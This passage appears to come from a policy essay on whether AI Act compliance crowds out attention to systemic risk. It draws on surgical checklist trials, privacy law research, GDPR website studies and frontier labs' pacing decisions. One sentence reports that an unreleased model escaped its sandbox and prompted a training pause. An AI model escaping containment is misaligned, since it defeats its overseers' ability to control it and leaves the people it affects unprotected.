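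Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, studied 3,733 patients before eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell by nearly half and complications by more than a third. A local investigator led the project at each hospital and was told where that hospital's practice was deficient. Staff received lectures, written materials or direct guidance, and the lead researchers visited every site.

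Ontario then introduced surgical checklists across its whole health system. Its health ministry decided to publish how often each hospital used one, and more than a third of the hospitals studied started in April 2010. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 procedures at 101 hospitals before and after the change and found no significant fall in deaths or complications. The odds of death were 9% lower afterward, with a margin of error from 20% lower to 3% higher. These data are compatible with a modest benefit, but not with the near-halving that Haynes and colleagues saw.

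Two later studies had comparison groups. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, introduced the checklist to five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals in random order, using those still waiting for it as controls. In South Carolina, 14 hospitals completed a voluntary twelve-step programme. During it, according to the Harvard Gazette's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post-surgical deaths*, they adapted the checklist to local conditions, tested it on a small scale and coached teams in using it. Mathias (2017) reports their death rates alongside those of the state's other 44 hospitals.

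| Place | Deaths before and after | Complications before and after | How the list came in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals worldwide | 1.5% to 0.8% | 11.0% to 7.0% | Local lead, feedback on weak spots, training, visits |
| Ontario, 101 hospitals | 0.71% to 0.65% (not significant) | 3.86% to 3.82% (not significant) | Public reporting of use; no formal team training required |
| Norway, two hospitals | 1.6% to 1.0% (not significant) | 19.9% to 11.5% | Standard lectures and materials, one specialty at a time |
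| South Carolina, 14 hospitals | 3.38% to 2.84% (other hospitals: 3.5% to 3.71%) | n/a | Voluntary, with local testing and coaching |

The Norwegian figure of 11.5% covers only operations in which the team used the whole list. If all operations after the list's introduction are included, the drop is 7.5 percentage points instead of 8.4, which is still large.

The pattern suggests that a list helps when a team adopts it as its own way of working, and does much less when a hospital must report using it. Urbach and colleagues themselves suspect poor adherence. Ontario's hospitals reported using the list in 92% of operations at first and at least 98% later. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* reports that the patient safety expert Lucian Leape doubted these figures. Urbach and colleagues also describe a Dutch hospital where, after the list became mandatory, teams fully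 completed it in only 39% of operations, and the odds of death fell only in those operations. They warn that selection probably explains much of this. A team operating on someone who is bleeding heavily is less likely to finish the list, and its patient is more likely to die.

Two details in the Ontario study fit this explanation poorly. Of the 101 hospitals, 97 said they had used a special intervention or educational programme to introduce the list. Hospitals that adopted it early, and so might have been more enthusiastic, did no better than those that adopted it late. Differences between the studies may account for part of the gap. Ontario's patients were at lower risk, and about 61% of the procedures were day cases. The study by Haynes and colleagues had no control group, and staff knew that researchers were watching their results. González Mariño (2024), in *Safety of surgery*, found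 that three meta-analyses all reported fewer deaths and complications with the list, but he rated confidence in them "critically low". The Norwegian trial is the best reason to think that the list has some real effect, and the way a hospital introduces it probably explains a good part of the difference in results.

None of these studies shows that the checklist freed anyone to think. Haynes and colleagues couldn't measure whether teams held the briefings, but they found that the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 56% to 83% after the checklist was introduced. Better timing alone can prevent many infections, so the routine items may account for most of the improvement.

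Even so, the surgical results differ from those of the fraud checklists, which made auditors less worried about clients who were committing fraud. One plausible reason is that the auditors worked through their lists alone, while surgical teams go through theirs aloud and ask one another about concerns. No study has compared the two kinds of list directly.

Companies preparing for the AI Act are closer to Ontario's position than to that of the eight hospitals, because they have a deadline and many will check their own compliance. Gains may also fade. *Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation in a Tunisian University Hospital* reports that compliance with the list peaked at 60% while staff were introducing it and then fell to 29.4%.

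### The allocation model with spillover

The allocation model can include both of the defenders' points. As before, the law raises the weight on compliance, a, from 1 to 3. Suppose the register and logs also double the value of an hour spent on systemic risk, because the analyst no longer spends weeks finding out which tools the company uses. The weight on systemic risk, b, then rises from 1 to 2. Suppose too that the law leads the company to double the team's hours to 200.

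The ratio of compliance hours to systemic risk hours is now (3/2)², or 2.25. Systemic risk gets 200/3.25, or about 62 hours, up from 50 before the law.

| After the law (a = 3) | Weight on systemic risk (b) | Total hours | Compliance hours | Systemic risk hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spillover, same hours | 1 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Spillover only | 2 | 100 | 69 | 31 |
| Extra hours only | 1 | 200 | 180 | 20 |
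| Spillover and extra hours | 2 | 200 | 138 | 62 |

Neither change is enough alone. With 200 hours, b has to reach about 1.73 before the team again spends its original 50 hours on systemic risk. With b at 2, the team needs a budget of about 163 hours to do so. If the budget stays at 100, b has to rise as much as a did, to 3. Nobody has estimated b for a real company.

While the team is still compiling the register, b is 1, so even a company that doubles its hours at once would spend only 20 on systemic risk. A researcher who visited in the law's first year would find crowding out, but one who returned after the register was complete might find the opposite.

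### Whether the capacity reaches wider risks

A company may build this capacity and never use it on systemic risk. The governance lead's objectives list the company's legal duties, and her manager judges her on those, so she can notice the shared vendor and have no reason to pursue it.

Under the meat rules, a company could have a plan without having looked very hard for hazards. When the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations at 44. At 42 of those, the hazard analysis, which was supposed to direct the plant's attention to new dangers, was incomplete. The 47 were less than 1% of all plants and may not have been typical. But Coglianese and Lazer give a reason to expect the same elsewhere, which is that a company gains little by writing down a hazard that inspectors are unlikely to spot, especially if the hazard is expensive to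 fix. Systemic risk fits that description well. An employer that recorded its competitors' use of the same hiring tool would be documenting a problem that no inspector had asked about and that it couldn't solve alone.

Defenders of this view can cite the history of chemical safety. In 1992, to protect workers, the US workplace safety regulator required companies that handled dangerous chemicals to analyse what could go wrong in each process. The Environmental Protection Agency later adopted a similar rule to protect the public outside the plant. The two agencies coordinated, so a company covered by both rules could use one management system. A plant that had already worked out which tanks might leak had done much of the analysis it needed to assess the risk to its neighbours under the second rule.

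Companies used the capacity they had built for a narrow duty to meet a wider one, probably at a lower cost than starting from scratch. But a second regulator imposed the wider duty, so the case doesn't show that the plants would have considered risks beyond the fence unprompted. It supports a more limited claim, that compliance makes wider scrutiny cheaper once someone demands it. An employer with a complete AI register, for example, could tell a regulator within a day which vendors it depends on.

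## The view that companies had little attention to systemic risk to lose

The team in the allocation model began with half its time on systemic risk, but few real companies are likely to start there. The nearest evidence, such as a survey of AI risk statements from 200 large companies, covers what companies say about risk, not how their staff spend their time. Still, there are good reasons to expect most companies to spend almost no time on systemic risk, with or without a law. If so, compliance had very little attention to crowd out, and a new governance lead with a complete register would be able to work on systemic risk, but nobody at the company would want that work done.

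### Who pays for the harm

An employer suffers from its hiring tool's ordinary mistakes, because it loses good candidates and may face discrimination claims. But when nine other employers buy the same tool, the extra harm falls on the applicants whom all ten reject, not on the employer. Economists call harm to people outside a decision an externality, and the usual example is a factory that saves money by dumping its waste into a river.

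In the earlier example, a shared tool that wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants shut 30,000 of 100,000 people out of all ten employers. Suppose one employer switches to an equally accurate tool whose errors are independent of the shared one. The number shut out of all ten drops to 9,000 (100,000 × 0.3 × 0.3), so the switch helps 21,000 people. If it costs €210,000, that is €10 for each of them. The employer pays the full cost, but its own records show no improvement because it still wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants.

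The company does gain something, because none of the other nine employers is competing for the 21,000 people who passed only its screen. An employer therefore has a commercial reason to care about shared tools. But it can act on that reason only if it knows which tools the others use, and a company that has never asked doesn't know the opportunity exists.

Courts could close some of the gap by making companies pay for the harm they cause to others. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wants AI companies to be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, but he doesn't think liability is enough. One of his critics, Mowshowitz (2026), agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that liability is vital but not enough, because the incentives don't line up. The hiring example shows one way this can happen. Each of the ten employers may have tested its tool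 with care, and none of them alone shut the applicant out of the market, so she would struggle to prove that any one of them was at fault.

### What a company cannot see

Even an employer that wanted to look for systemic risk would have little data to examine. It knows about its own applicants, but the vendor may refuse to name its other customers, and asking competitors how they screen candidates could raise questions under competition law. A vendor has data from more employers, as pymetrics did with its records from 156 of them, but it doesn't know how the same applicants fare with another vendor's tool.

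Companies that build the underlying models have more expertise but are, in some respects, less able to see systemic risk. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the term "diffusion effects" for what happens when many people deploy AI systems that interact with one another. One such effect is monoculture, as in the hiring example. Another is a cascading failure, in which AI agents in a connected system such as a financial market trigger one another's actions. A trading agent that sells when prices fall may be sensible by itself, but its sale lowers the price and prompts the next agent to sell. Goemans and colleagues argue that nobody can predict these effects by examining a model. Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if more of the responsibility for AI risk moved away from developers. However, Goemans and colleagues do say that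 developers should keep testing their models and also monitor them after release.

The data is lacking partly because employers have little incentive to pool it. US airlines compete hard, yet they pool safety data in a programme they run with the Federal Aviation Administration. Employers could in principle do the same with data on hiring tools, if enough of them had a reason to pay for it.

### The allocation model when a company barely cares

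In the allocation model, this view corresponds to lowering b, the team's weight on systemic risk, from 1 to 0.1. Before the law, the ratio of compliance hours to systemic risk hours is then (1/0.1)², or 100 to 1, so systemic risk gets about one hour in a hundred. After the law raises a to 3, the ratio is 900 to 1, and systemic risk gets about seven minutes in a hundred hours.

| Situation | Weight on compliance (a) | Weight on systemic risk (b) | Total hours | Monthly time on systemic risk |
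|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 1 | 0.1 | 100 | 59 minutes |
| After the law | 3 | 0.1 | 100 | 7 minutes |
| After the law, double the hours | 3 | 0.1 | 200 | 13 minutes |
| After the law, with spillover | 3 | 0.2 | 100 | 27 minutes |
| After the law, with both | 3 | 0.2 | 200 | 53 minutes |
| After the law, if the company came to care | 3 | 1 | 100 | 10 hours |

The company has lost 89% of its time on systemic risk, compared with 80% for the attentive team, but that amounts to very few hours. A study that reported only percentages would find severe crowding out at a company where compliance had made little practical difference.

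Counting hours understates the loss somewhat, because the first hour on a subject achieves the most. One hour is enough to call a vendor and ask who else uses its product. This company loses about a fiftieth as many hours as the attentive team, but about a sixth as much of what the time achieves (√s). That is still a small loss, but it would be an exaggeration to say the company had nothing to lose.

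The table is also discouraging for defenders of compliance. With b at 0.1, doubling both the hours and the value of each hour doesn't quite restore the original 59 minutes. Abolishing the paperwork would restore only those 59 minutes. Only a large rise in b produces serious attention, and that requires somebody to give the company a reason to care.

### Leaving systemic risk to public bodies

Some scholars of AI governance conclude that companies are the wrong bodies to examine systemic risk. They would have each company that deploys AI assess the harms of its own specific uses rather than the whole range of possible risks. Policymakers would map the wider system that produces a harm, and governments would fund the testing and outside expertise needed to deal with it. Under this division of labour, a short checklist about one company's systems is about the right size, and it matters much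 less whether it crowds out a wider inquiry that the company was badly placed to make.

Finance went through a similar change after the 2008 crisis. Bank supervisors had mostly asked whether each bank was sound, an approach called microprudential supervision. Banks that each behave prudently can still bring one another down. Suppose ten banks each hold €100 of assets and €8 of capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, and must keep capital at 8% of assets. If each loses €2, it has €6 of capital against €98 of assets, or about 6.1%. To get back to 8%, each bank sells €23 of assets and repays debt, which leaves it with €75 of assets and satisfies its supervisor. But if all ten selling at once lowers the price of their remaining assets by 2%, each is left with €4.50 of capital against €73.50 of assets. That is about 6.1% again, so the banks have to sell more.

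Macroprudential supervision means watching the whole system for this kind of feedback. The European Union created the European Systemic Risk Board to do this, the United States created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, and the United Kingdom gave the job to a committee at the Bank of England. Authorities can make banks build up extra capital during a boom so that they don't all have to sell assets in a slump. Some run system-wide exercises to see how different firms' reactions to the same shock combine.

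The parallel with banking supports the division of labour only in part. System-level supervisors depend on reports that individual banks file in standard formats. Regulators also didn't excuse the largest banks from thinking about the system, and they require around thirty of them to hold extra capital because their failure would hurt so many others. Capital is also measured in euros, which officials can add up across banks, but nobody has a comparable unit for harms such as job applicants being shut out of a market or workers gradually ceasing to question a machine.

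### What one company's delay achieves

The developers of the most advanced AI models are the closest equivalent to those thirty banks, and one of them recently gave up time to reduce a risk that falls mostly on others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. The company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. No law required the delay, and Amodei said no security incident had prompted it. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

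The next day, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated the effect. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that, in the project's modelling, the company's six-week delay to its next big model puts back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The forecasters think this is a slight underestimate.

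That comparison makes the neglect argument look slightly stronger than it is. The delay applied to one training run, and Anthropic continued its research in the meantime, which presumably explains much of why the effect was small. A company that stopped more of its work could have had a larger effect. The estimate also measures only time, and better protection against theft could be very valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later.

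Anthropic's other measure would do more. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such waits would delay superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people.

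| Measure | Estimate by | Median or modelled delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run six weeks late | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities: 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait before each new model helps with research | Lifland | Full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks; nearly all white-collar work: about 4 weeks |
| The same 14-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence: 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence: 126 days |
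| 60- to 90-day wait | Lifland | Full automation of AI research: about 2 months; nearly all white-collar work: about 3.5–5 months |

The two sets of figures aren't independent, since both come from the same group's modelling, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is wide. He also wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. Still, Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for legislation covering every leading developer, while Anthropic is trying 14 days on its own, about a sixth to a quarter as long. An experiment may reasonably start small, but the externality argument also predicts a shorter wait from a company that takes the risk seriously and has competitors.

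### Whether one company brings others along

The neglect argument is weaker for frontier model developers than for employers. Goemans and colleagues note that training frontier models costs so much that a few companies do most of the work. Each makes up a large part of the system it affects, like a vendor used by ten employers, and so bears more responsibility for what happens to that system.

A developer's example might also spread. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and gives recruitment as an example. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He thinks the effect is strongest when the company setting the example leads the field, and he admits that leading also speeds the field up. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic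 thereby draws others into the race for superintelligence as well as the one for safety, and that its idea of the top falls far short of what is needed. He also worries that recruits might name the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead its rivals.

Events in 2026 give Amodei some support. In September he committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, with offices, badges and company laptops. Within days, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a "great idea" and said his company would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Altman's statement was only a promise, but it was specific.

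The evidence on slowing down is harder to interpret. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on a single Saturday in September. They may have been following one another, but ABC News points out that an Anthropic researcher had recently resigned with a dire warning about AI, and all four could have been responding to that. OpenAI certainly wasn't copying Anthropic's training delay, because a scare of its own had moved it to act three months earlier. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

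Employees of these companies doubt that setting an example is enough. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from July, 1,386 of them wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and they asked the US government to support international tools for slowing everyone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by carrying on whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. Amodei concedes much of this point by asking for legislation.

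The Anthropic delay is itself open to doubt. A commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) LessWrong post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether the company might simply have finished a round of pretraining and been about to turn to other work anyway. Another replied that a fake pause announced so publicly would tempt someone to blow the whistle. Outsiders can't settle this without seeing Anthropic's original training schedule.

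Even a genuine delay is weak evidence about the ten employers. Anthropic's founders set it up with AI risk in mind, its name is attached to its models, and many of its recruits chose it for its safety practices. A retailer that buys a screening tool has none of these reasons to ask who else bought it. Neglect therefore describes the thousands of companies that use AI better than it describes the few that build the most capable models, with large vendors somewhere in between.

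### Four questions that divide the views

| Question | Compliance crowds out attention | Compliance builds capacity | Companies had little to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does compliance replace protection with paper? | Often, because a finished form reassures people | Less often, if companies plan in earnest | For systemic risk, there was little protection to replace |
| Does it consume a fixed budget of attention or enlarge it? | It consumes a budget that is hard to expand, especially senior managers' time | It brings new staff, data and board time | Either way, systemic risk gets almost none of it |
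| Would companies look at wide harms unprompted? | Some did, and would again if they had the time | More would once they had the means | Very few, mainly the largest developers |
| Can a duty to look stay serious? | Only if it doesn't become another form | Yes, with inspectors and usable data | Only if somebody outside has a reason to check |

Privacy law is a good test of the first question because companies have had years to turn it into either protection or paperwork. Sustainability reporting bears on the second because it gave many companies a lot of new reporting to do and, in some cases, a larger team to do it. The third depends on what companies examine when the law leaves them a choice. Their preparations for the AI Act may show this, since its high-risk duties do not yet apply.

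The fourth is the hardest for people who think neglect is the main problem. If companies don't look for systemic risks because the harm falls on others, ordering them to look doesn't change who bears the harm, so they can comply with as little curiosity as before. Meat plants have some incentive to look, since their own customers might fall ill, yet most of those that US officials reviewed in depth had a hazard plan with an incomplete hazard analysis. The largest online platforms have had to assess systemic risks every year since 2023, but these include harms to elections and public debate that may never affect the platforms' finances.

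## Privacy compliance: does paperwork replace protection?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) became enforceable on 25 May 2018, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has policed companies' privacy practices since the mid-1990s, so companies have had plenty of time to respond with either protection or paperwork. Interviews with people who do privacy work suggest that a good deal of it is paperwork, at least in large technology companies. But researchers have drawn quite different conclusions from such interviews, and none of them set out to measure what compliance work displaced.

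### How a company's forms become the law

In *Working Law* (2016), the American sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that workplaces were still so unequal fifty years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 partly because of how employers had responded to it. The Act banned discrimination without defining it or explaining how a court should recognise it. Personnel managers and company lawyers filled the gap, mostly aiming to keep their employers out of court. They wrote anti-discrimination policies, appointed diversity officers and set up internal complaint procedures, and the most popular ideas spread quickly between companies.

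At first, judges only mentioned that an employer had a complaint procedure. Later they treated the procedure as evidence that the employer had not discriminated, and eventually some treated its mere existence as enough. Edelman called this process legal endogeneity, because the law's meaning came from the organisations it was supposed to govern. An unenforced policy or a diversity officer with no power can satisfy a court that reasons this way.

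The US Supreme Court contributed to this in 1998, when it held in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* that an employer could defend itself against a harassment claim partly by showing that it had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment. Although the test is whether the employer took reasonable care, a written procedure is the easiest evidence to show a judge.

### Four steps from a vague duty to a paper trail

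The law professor Ari Waldman thinks privacy law is going the same way. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), he follows Edelman's process through four steps.

The problem starts with vague law. The GDPR requires privacy "by design and by default" but leaves engineers to guess what that means for a product. Consent must be "unambiguous" for ordinary data and "explicit" for sensitive data, but official guidance doesn't make clear which kinds of click meet each standard. The FTC faults companies for failing to give "adequate" notice but has never defined the word, and it brings only about ten privacy cases a year, so lawyers have few examples to work from. Companies therefore interpret the rules first, and their interpretation may be well established before any court gives its own.

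Next, the professionals who interpret the law frame it in terms of risk to the company. The GDPR is concerned with risk to the people whose data a company holds, and everyone Waldman asked about this at two industry conferences knew that. But a deputy general counsel told him that many of the risk programmes he had seen were more about fines, lawsuits and bad publicity, and a partner at a large law firm agreed. Waldman grants that this framing has its uses, because a possible fine of 4% of global revenue gets executives to treat privacy as a priority. It also changes how much protection a company considers enough, because a company trying to avoid a fine will ask how much data it can keep rather than what data it needs.

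Companies then build structures that fit the framing. Lawyers and privacy staff at three big US technology companies told Waldman that they often used checklists. A former Google employee remembered a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead." An engineer who had worked at Google and Microsoft thought the privacy team didn't want to get in the way of new designs.

Waldman's best example of compliance on paper is an assessment of Google's privacy programme that the FTC ordered and an outside firm carried out in 2012. An assessment can start from management's own statements, whereas an audit requires the auditor to examine the evidence independently. The assessor concluded, in words that closely followed the FTC's order, that Google had a process for identifying privacy risks. As support, it cited Google's answers to its questions.

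The last step is deference, when courts and regulators accept the structures as compliance. Waldman's case is weakest here, and he says himself that it is still hard to assess. In a 2000 complaint against the retailer Toysmart, the FTC mentioned that an outside organisation had certified the company's privacy policy with a seal. That is closer to a passing mention than to a finding that the seal was enough. In 2014, the FTC sued the company behind such seals, TRUSTe, for skipping annual checks it had promised to make, so the regulator could look beyond a seal. Waldman's stronger evidence is the FTC's 2019 settlement with Facebook. He argues that it let assessors rely entirely on documents Facebook provided, even though the company had misled the FTC in earlier assessments.

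### What the interviews can and can't tell us

Waldman attended industry conferences, interviewed privacy professionals, lawyers and engineers, surveyed vendors of compliance software and watched their product demonstrations. He found some interviewees through earlier ones, which tends to produce people who know one another and may think alike, so he recruited others at engineering conferences and through mailing lists. He also read trade journals and sat in on webinars, because people may give a researcher a flattering account of their work.

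His clearest number comes from 13 compliance professionals, 11 of whom agreed with a New York executive who said, "we document everything so we have a log when someone comes after us." The answer is unflattering, which makes it more believable. But the GDPR itself requires records of data processing, so a company has to keep a log whatever its motives, and a person can keep one defensively and still protect customers well. A sample of 13 can show that this attitude exists and how it works, but not what share of companies have it.

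Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), for which they interviewed privacy officers in the United States, Germany, Britain, France and Spain. They found the strongest corporate practices in Germany and the United States, where the duties were vaguer. Companies in France and Spain, where the rules were more detailed, leaned towards compliance processes. Some American officers described themselves as stewards of people's data and treated the law as a minimum.

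Waldman thinks companies use the law's vagueness to weaken it. Bamberger and Mulligan think vagueness can give a privacy officer power, provided that regulators are active. A company can hand a list of legal requirements to a junior employee, but when nobody knows exactly what an active regulator will object to next, executives need someone senior who can predict it.

Both accounts could be true of the same company. Bamberger and Mulligan chose officers whom their field regarded as leaders, so their interviews show what the job can be at its best. Waldman also talked to engineers, and in earlier research he had found that many engineers understood privacy more narrowly than officers did and made decisions about it case by case. An officer can honestly report that the board listens to her while a design team several levels down treats her approval as a box to tick.

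Even at their best, privacy officers looked after one company's relationship with its customers, staff and the public. Their role doesn't require them to consider what happens when thousands of companies interpret the same duty in the same way.

### Impact assessments

A data protection impact assessment should make a company think about the risks to people while it can still change or abandon its plan. Waldman worries that many companies treat completing the document as an end in itself. He cites a data protection journal article that acknowledged the duty to consider risks to people but mostly discussed how an assessment could reduce a company's exposure to penalties.

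Waldman (2022) argues in *Privacy, Practice, and Performance* that repetition shapes what professionals think the law is, so that people who complete enough assessments and internal audits come to believe that privacy law consists of filling out documents. That belief would carry over to the next project, so its effect would go beyond the false comfort of a completed form on the current one. It also matters for AI governance, because privacy teams are taking on AI work.

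The argument is plausible, but it rests on how professionals talk about assessments and on theories of habit. Researchers could get better evidence by following a few hundred assessments to see how many led a company to change or drop a project. If almost none did, that would suggest symbolic compliance. But the count could mislead, because a company whose engineers think about privacy early will have less to change by the time of the assessment. Researchers would need to see the first design as well as the final one, and companies rarely show outsiders either. The GDPR doesn't require companies to publish their assessments, so outsiders can't combine them the way they can combine pollution reports from the US Toxics Release Inventory.

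### What websites did when the GDPR arrived

Most websites use outside technology vendors to sell advertising space, count visitors, play videos or connect to social media. When someone loads a page, their browser contacts these vendors and often sends them an identifier that counts as personal data. Outsiders can rarely see data sharing between companies, but on websites it is easy to observe.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied how companies responded to the GDPR. They took the 2,000 most visited websites in each of the 28 countries then in the EU, in the United States and Canada, and worldwide. After removing duplicates and sites their software could never load, they had 27,303. The software visited each homepage as if from France and recorded every outside vendor the browser contacted, once just before the law became enforceable on 25 May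 2018 and 13 more times by early December.

The average site used 14.5 vendors before the deadline and 12.4 a week after it, a fall of about 15%. Three quarters of the drop came within days of the deadline, so most sites apparently waited until the last minute. The vendor market also became about 17% more concentrated, because sites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors.

Websites can share less data even as a dominant vendor comes to account for more of the links between sites and vendors, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 100 websites all use the same dominant advertising vendor, and each also uses one of ten small vendors, with ten sites to each small vendor. The dominant vendor has 100 of the 200 links, or 50%. If 40 sites, spread evenly across the small vendors, then drop their small vendor to share less data, the dominant vendor has 100 of 160 links, or 62.5%.

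Johnson and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all market shares, which reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. In the example, the index rises from 2,750 to about 4,050. Yet a privacy officer at any of the 40 sites, who has no reason to check the other 39, would record only an improvement, because her site now sends visitors' data to one fewer company.

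The real market had hundreds of vendors, so its figure started much lower, at 146, and rose to 171. The largest categories changed as follows.

| Type of vendor | Vendors per site, one week after | Vendors per site, end of 2018 | Concentration, one week after | Concentration, end of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −14.9% | +0.3% | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | −24.1% | −6.3% | +25.3% | +6.3% |
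| Hosting | −9.7% | +5.0% | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | −10.9% | −1.6% | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | −11.5% | −3.2% | +3.8% | −3.6% |

Google and Facebook account for the overall increase in concentration. Without them, the market would have become slightly less concentrated. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival, then dropped one, kept Google 98.9% of the time. Concentration also rose much more among vendors likely to handle personal data (19.3%) than among other vendors (5.6%). Johnson and colleagues checked whether visitors had caused the increase by consenting more readily to well-known companies. Concentration rose by 25 points both on sites with consent or cookie-notice tools and on sites without them, so the websites' own choices were probably responsible.

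It is less clear that anyone was worse off. Google lost sites too, and its share grew because its rivals lost more. Google Analytics, its tool for counting visitors, fell from 78.3% of the sites to 72.0%. Someone worried about one company tracking everyone could call that a small improvement, while a competition regulator would see smaller rivals losing ground. In 2021, Britain's competition and privacy regulators issued a joint statement acknowledging the tension between their jobs.

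The study has no proper control group, because sites outside the EU also changed their behaviour for European visitors, and only one of its scans came before the deadline. The sudden drop is still hard to explain by anything except the GDPR, but the later figures are less certain. Vendor use had grown by about 6% in the year before the deadline, so the GDPR may have had a small lasting effect even though use returned to its old level by December. *Privacy and Market Concentration*, the version published in *Management Science* in 2023, gives the same headline figures.

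### Real changes, company risk and missing hours

The cuts were substantive, since visitors' browsers contacted fewer companies, but the changes that followed look more like symbolic compliance. The share of sites using consent or cookie-notice tools rose from 9.5% to 17.1% during 2018, while the number of vendors returned to its starting level. Johnson and colleagues cite other research which found that most consent requests steered visitors towards agreeing, and that sites contacted vendors before visitors had agreed.

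Adopting a consent tool explains less than 2% of the rebound in vendors, so there is little evidence that sites treated the consent paperwork as permission to bring vendors back. Weak enforcement may have contributed more. Regulators fined nobody in this industry until December 2020, and 21 of 30 national authorities said in a survey that they lacked the staff, money or technology they needed. Websites in 2018 had the vague duties that Bamberger and Mulligan describe but not the active regulators, and the drop in vendors didn't last in most categories.

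Sites with a small share of European visitors cut about twice as many vendors as sites whose visitors were mostly European, although they had less European data to protect. Johnson and colleagues suggest this is because the maximum fine is a percentage of global revenue, so a site earning little from Europe risked almost as much as one earning everything there, for far less reward. If they are right, the sites were responding to the risk to themselves, which fits Waldman's account of risk framing.

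The interviews and website scans didn't record how privacy staff spent their time, so they can't show crowding out. Waldman writes that a narrow focus on avoiding risk "distracts corporate attention from more important, substantive mandates", but he doesn't measure this effect. The mandates he means are also privacy law's own aims, such as giving users control over their data, so neglecting them while producing paperwork is symbolic compliance.

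Vendor concentration is a different problem because it arose from the choices of many companies together. Compliance helped to cause it, but keeping the biggest vendor was reasonable for each site, since that vendor's product might be better and its lawyers could offer more reassurance. A site owner with unlimited time might well have made the same choice, unless somebody had been responsible for concentration across all the sites.

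In *Privacy Law's Reality Check*, Corren (2026) reviews empirical studies from law, computer science and economics and concludes that current privacy laws fall short under either of the two main conceptions of privacy. She attributes this mainly to a mismatch between the laws' aims and methods and the way the data economy works. She also argues that regulators and researchers focus too much on procedural compliance and observable behaviour, and neglect companies' hidden data practices and the wider effects of a business model built on surveillance. If she is right, paperwork may be absorbing the attention of regulators and researchers as well as companies. She recommends stronger protection of privacy itself and closer empirical study of the information economy.

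### Lighter paperwork in the EU

EU lawmakers are now rewriting the GDPR, partly to reduce its paperwork. The European Commission proposed the changes in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that also included the later dates for the AI Act's high-risk duties. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports a projected saving of €5 billion by 2029 for the whole package.

The AI Act changes are already law, but the GDPR changes are not. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) reports that the member states settled their position on 21 October 2026. They then had to negotiate a final text with the European Parliament, whose members had filed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the Council wants to keep the GDPR's definition of personal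 data, make AI training easier and update the rules on third-party cookies. Many of the vendors in the website study used these cookies.

Critics say the Council is removing protection along with paperwork. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection"), argues that simpler rules on using data would often weaken privacy. The Vienna privacy campaign group noyb, in the headline of its post *AI* (2026), calls the change "digital expropriation" of Europeans for AI companies.

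A reform that cut only paperwork would be a useful test of crowding out. Researchers could ask privacy teams how they spent the hours saved, and whether any went to risks beyond their own company. But this reform would also change what companies may do with personal data, so a privacy team might have more spare time or a new set of AI training projects to review.

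## Sustainability reporting: does it use up attention or bring more of it?

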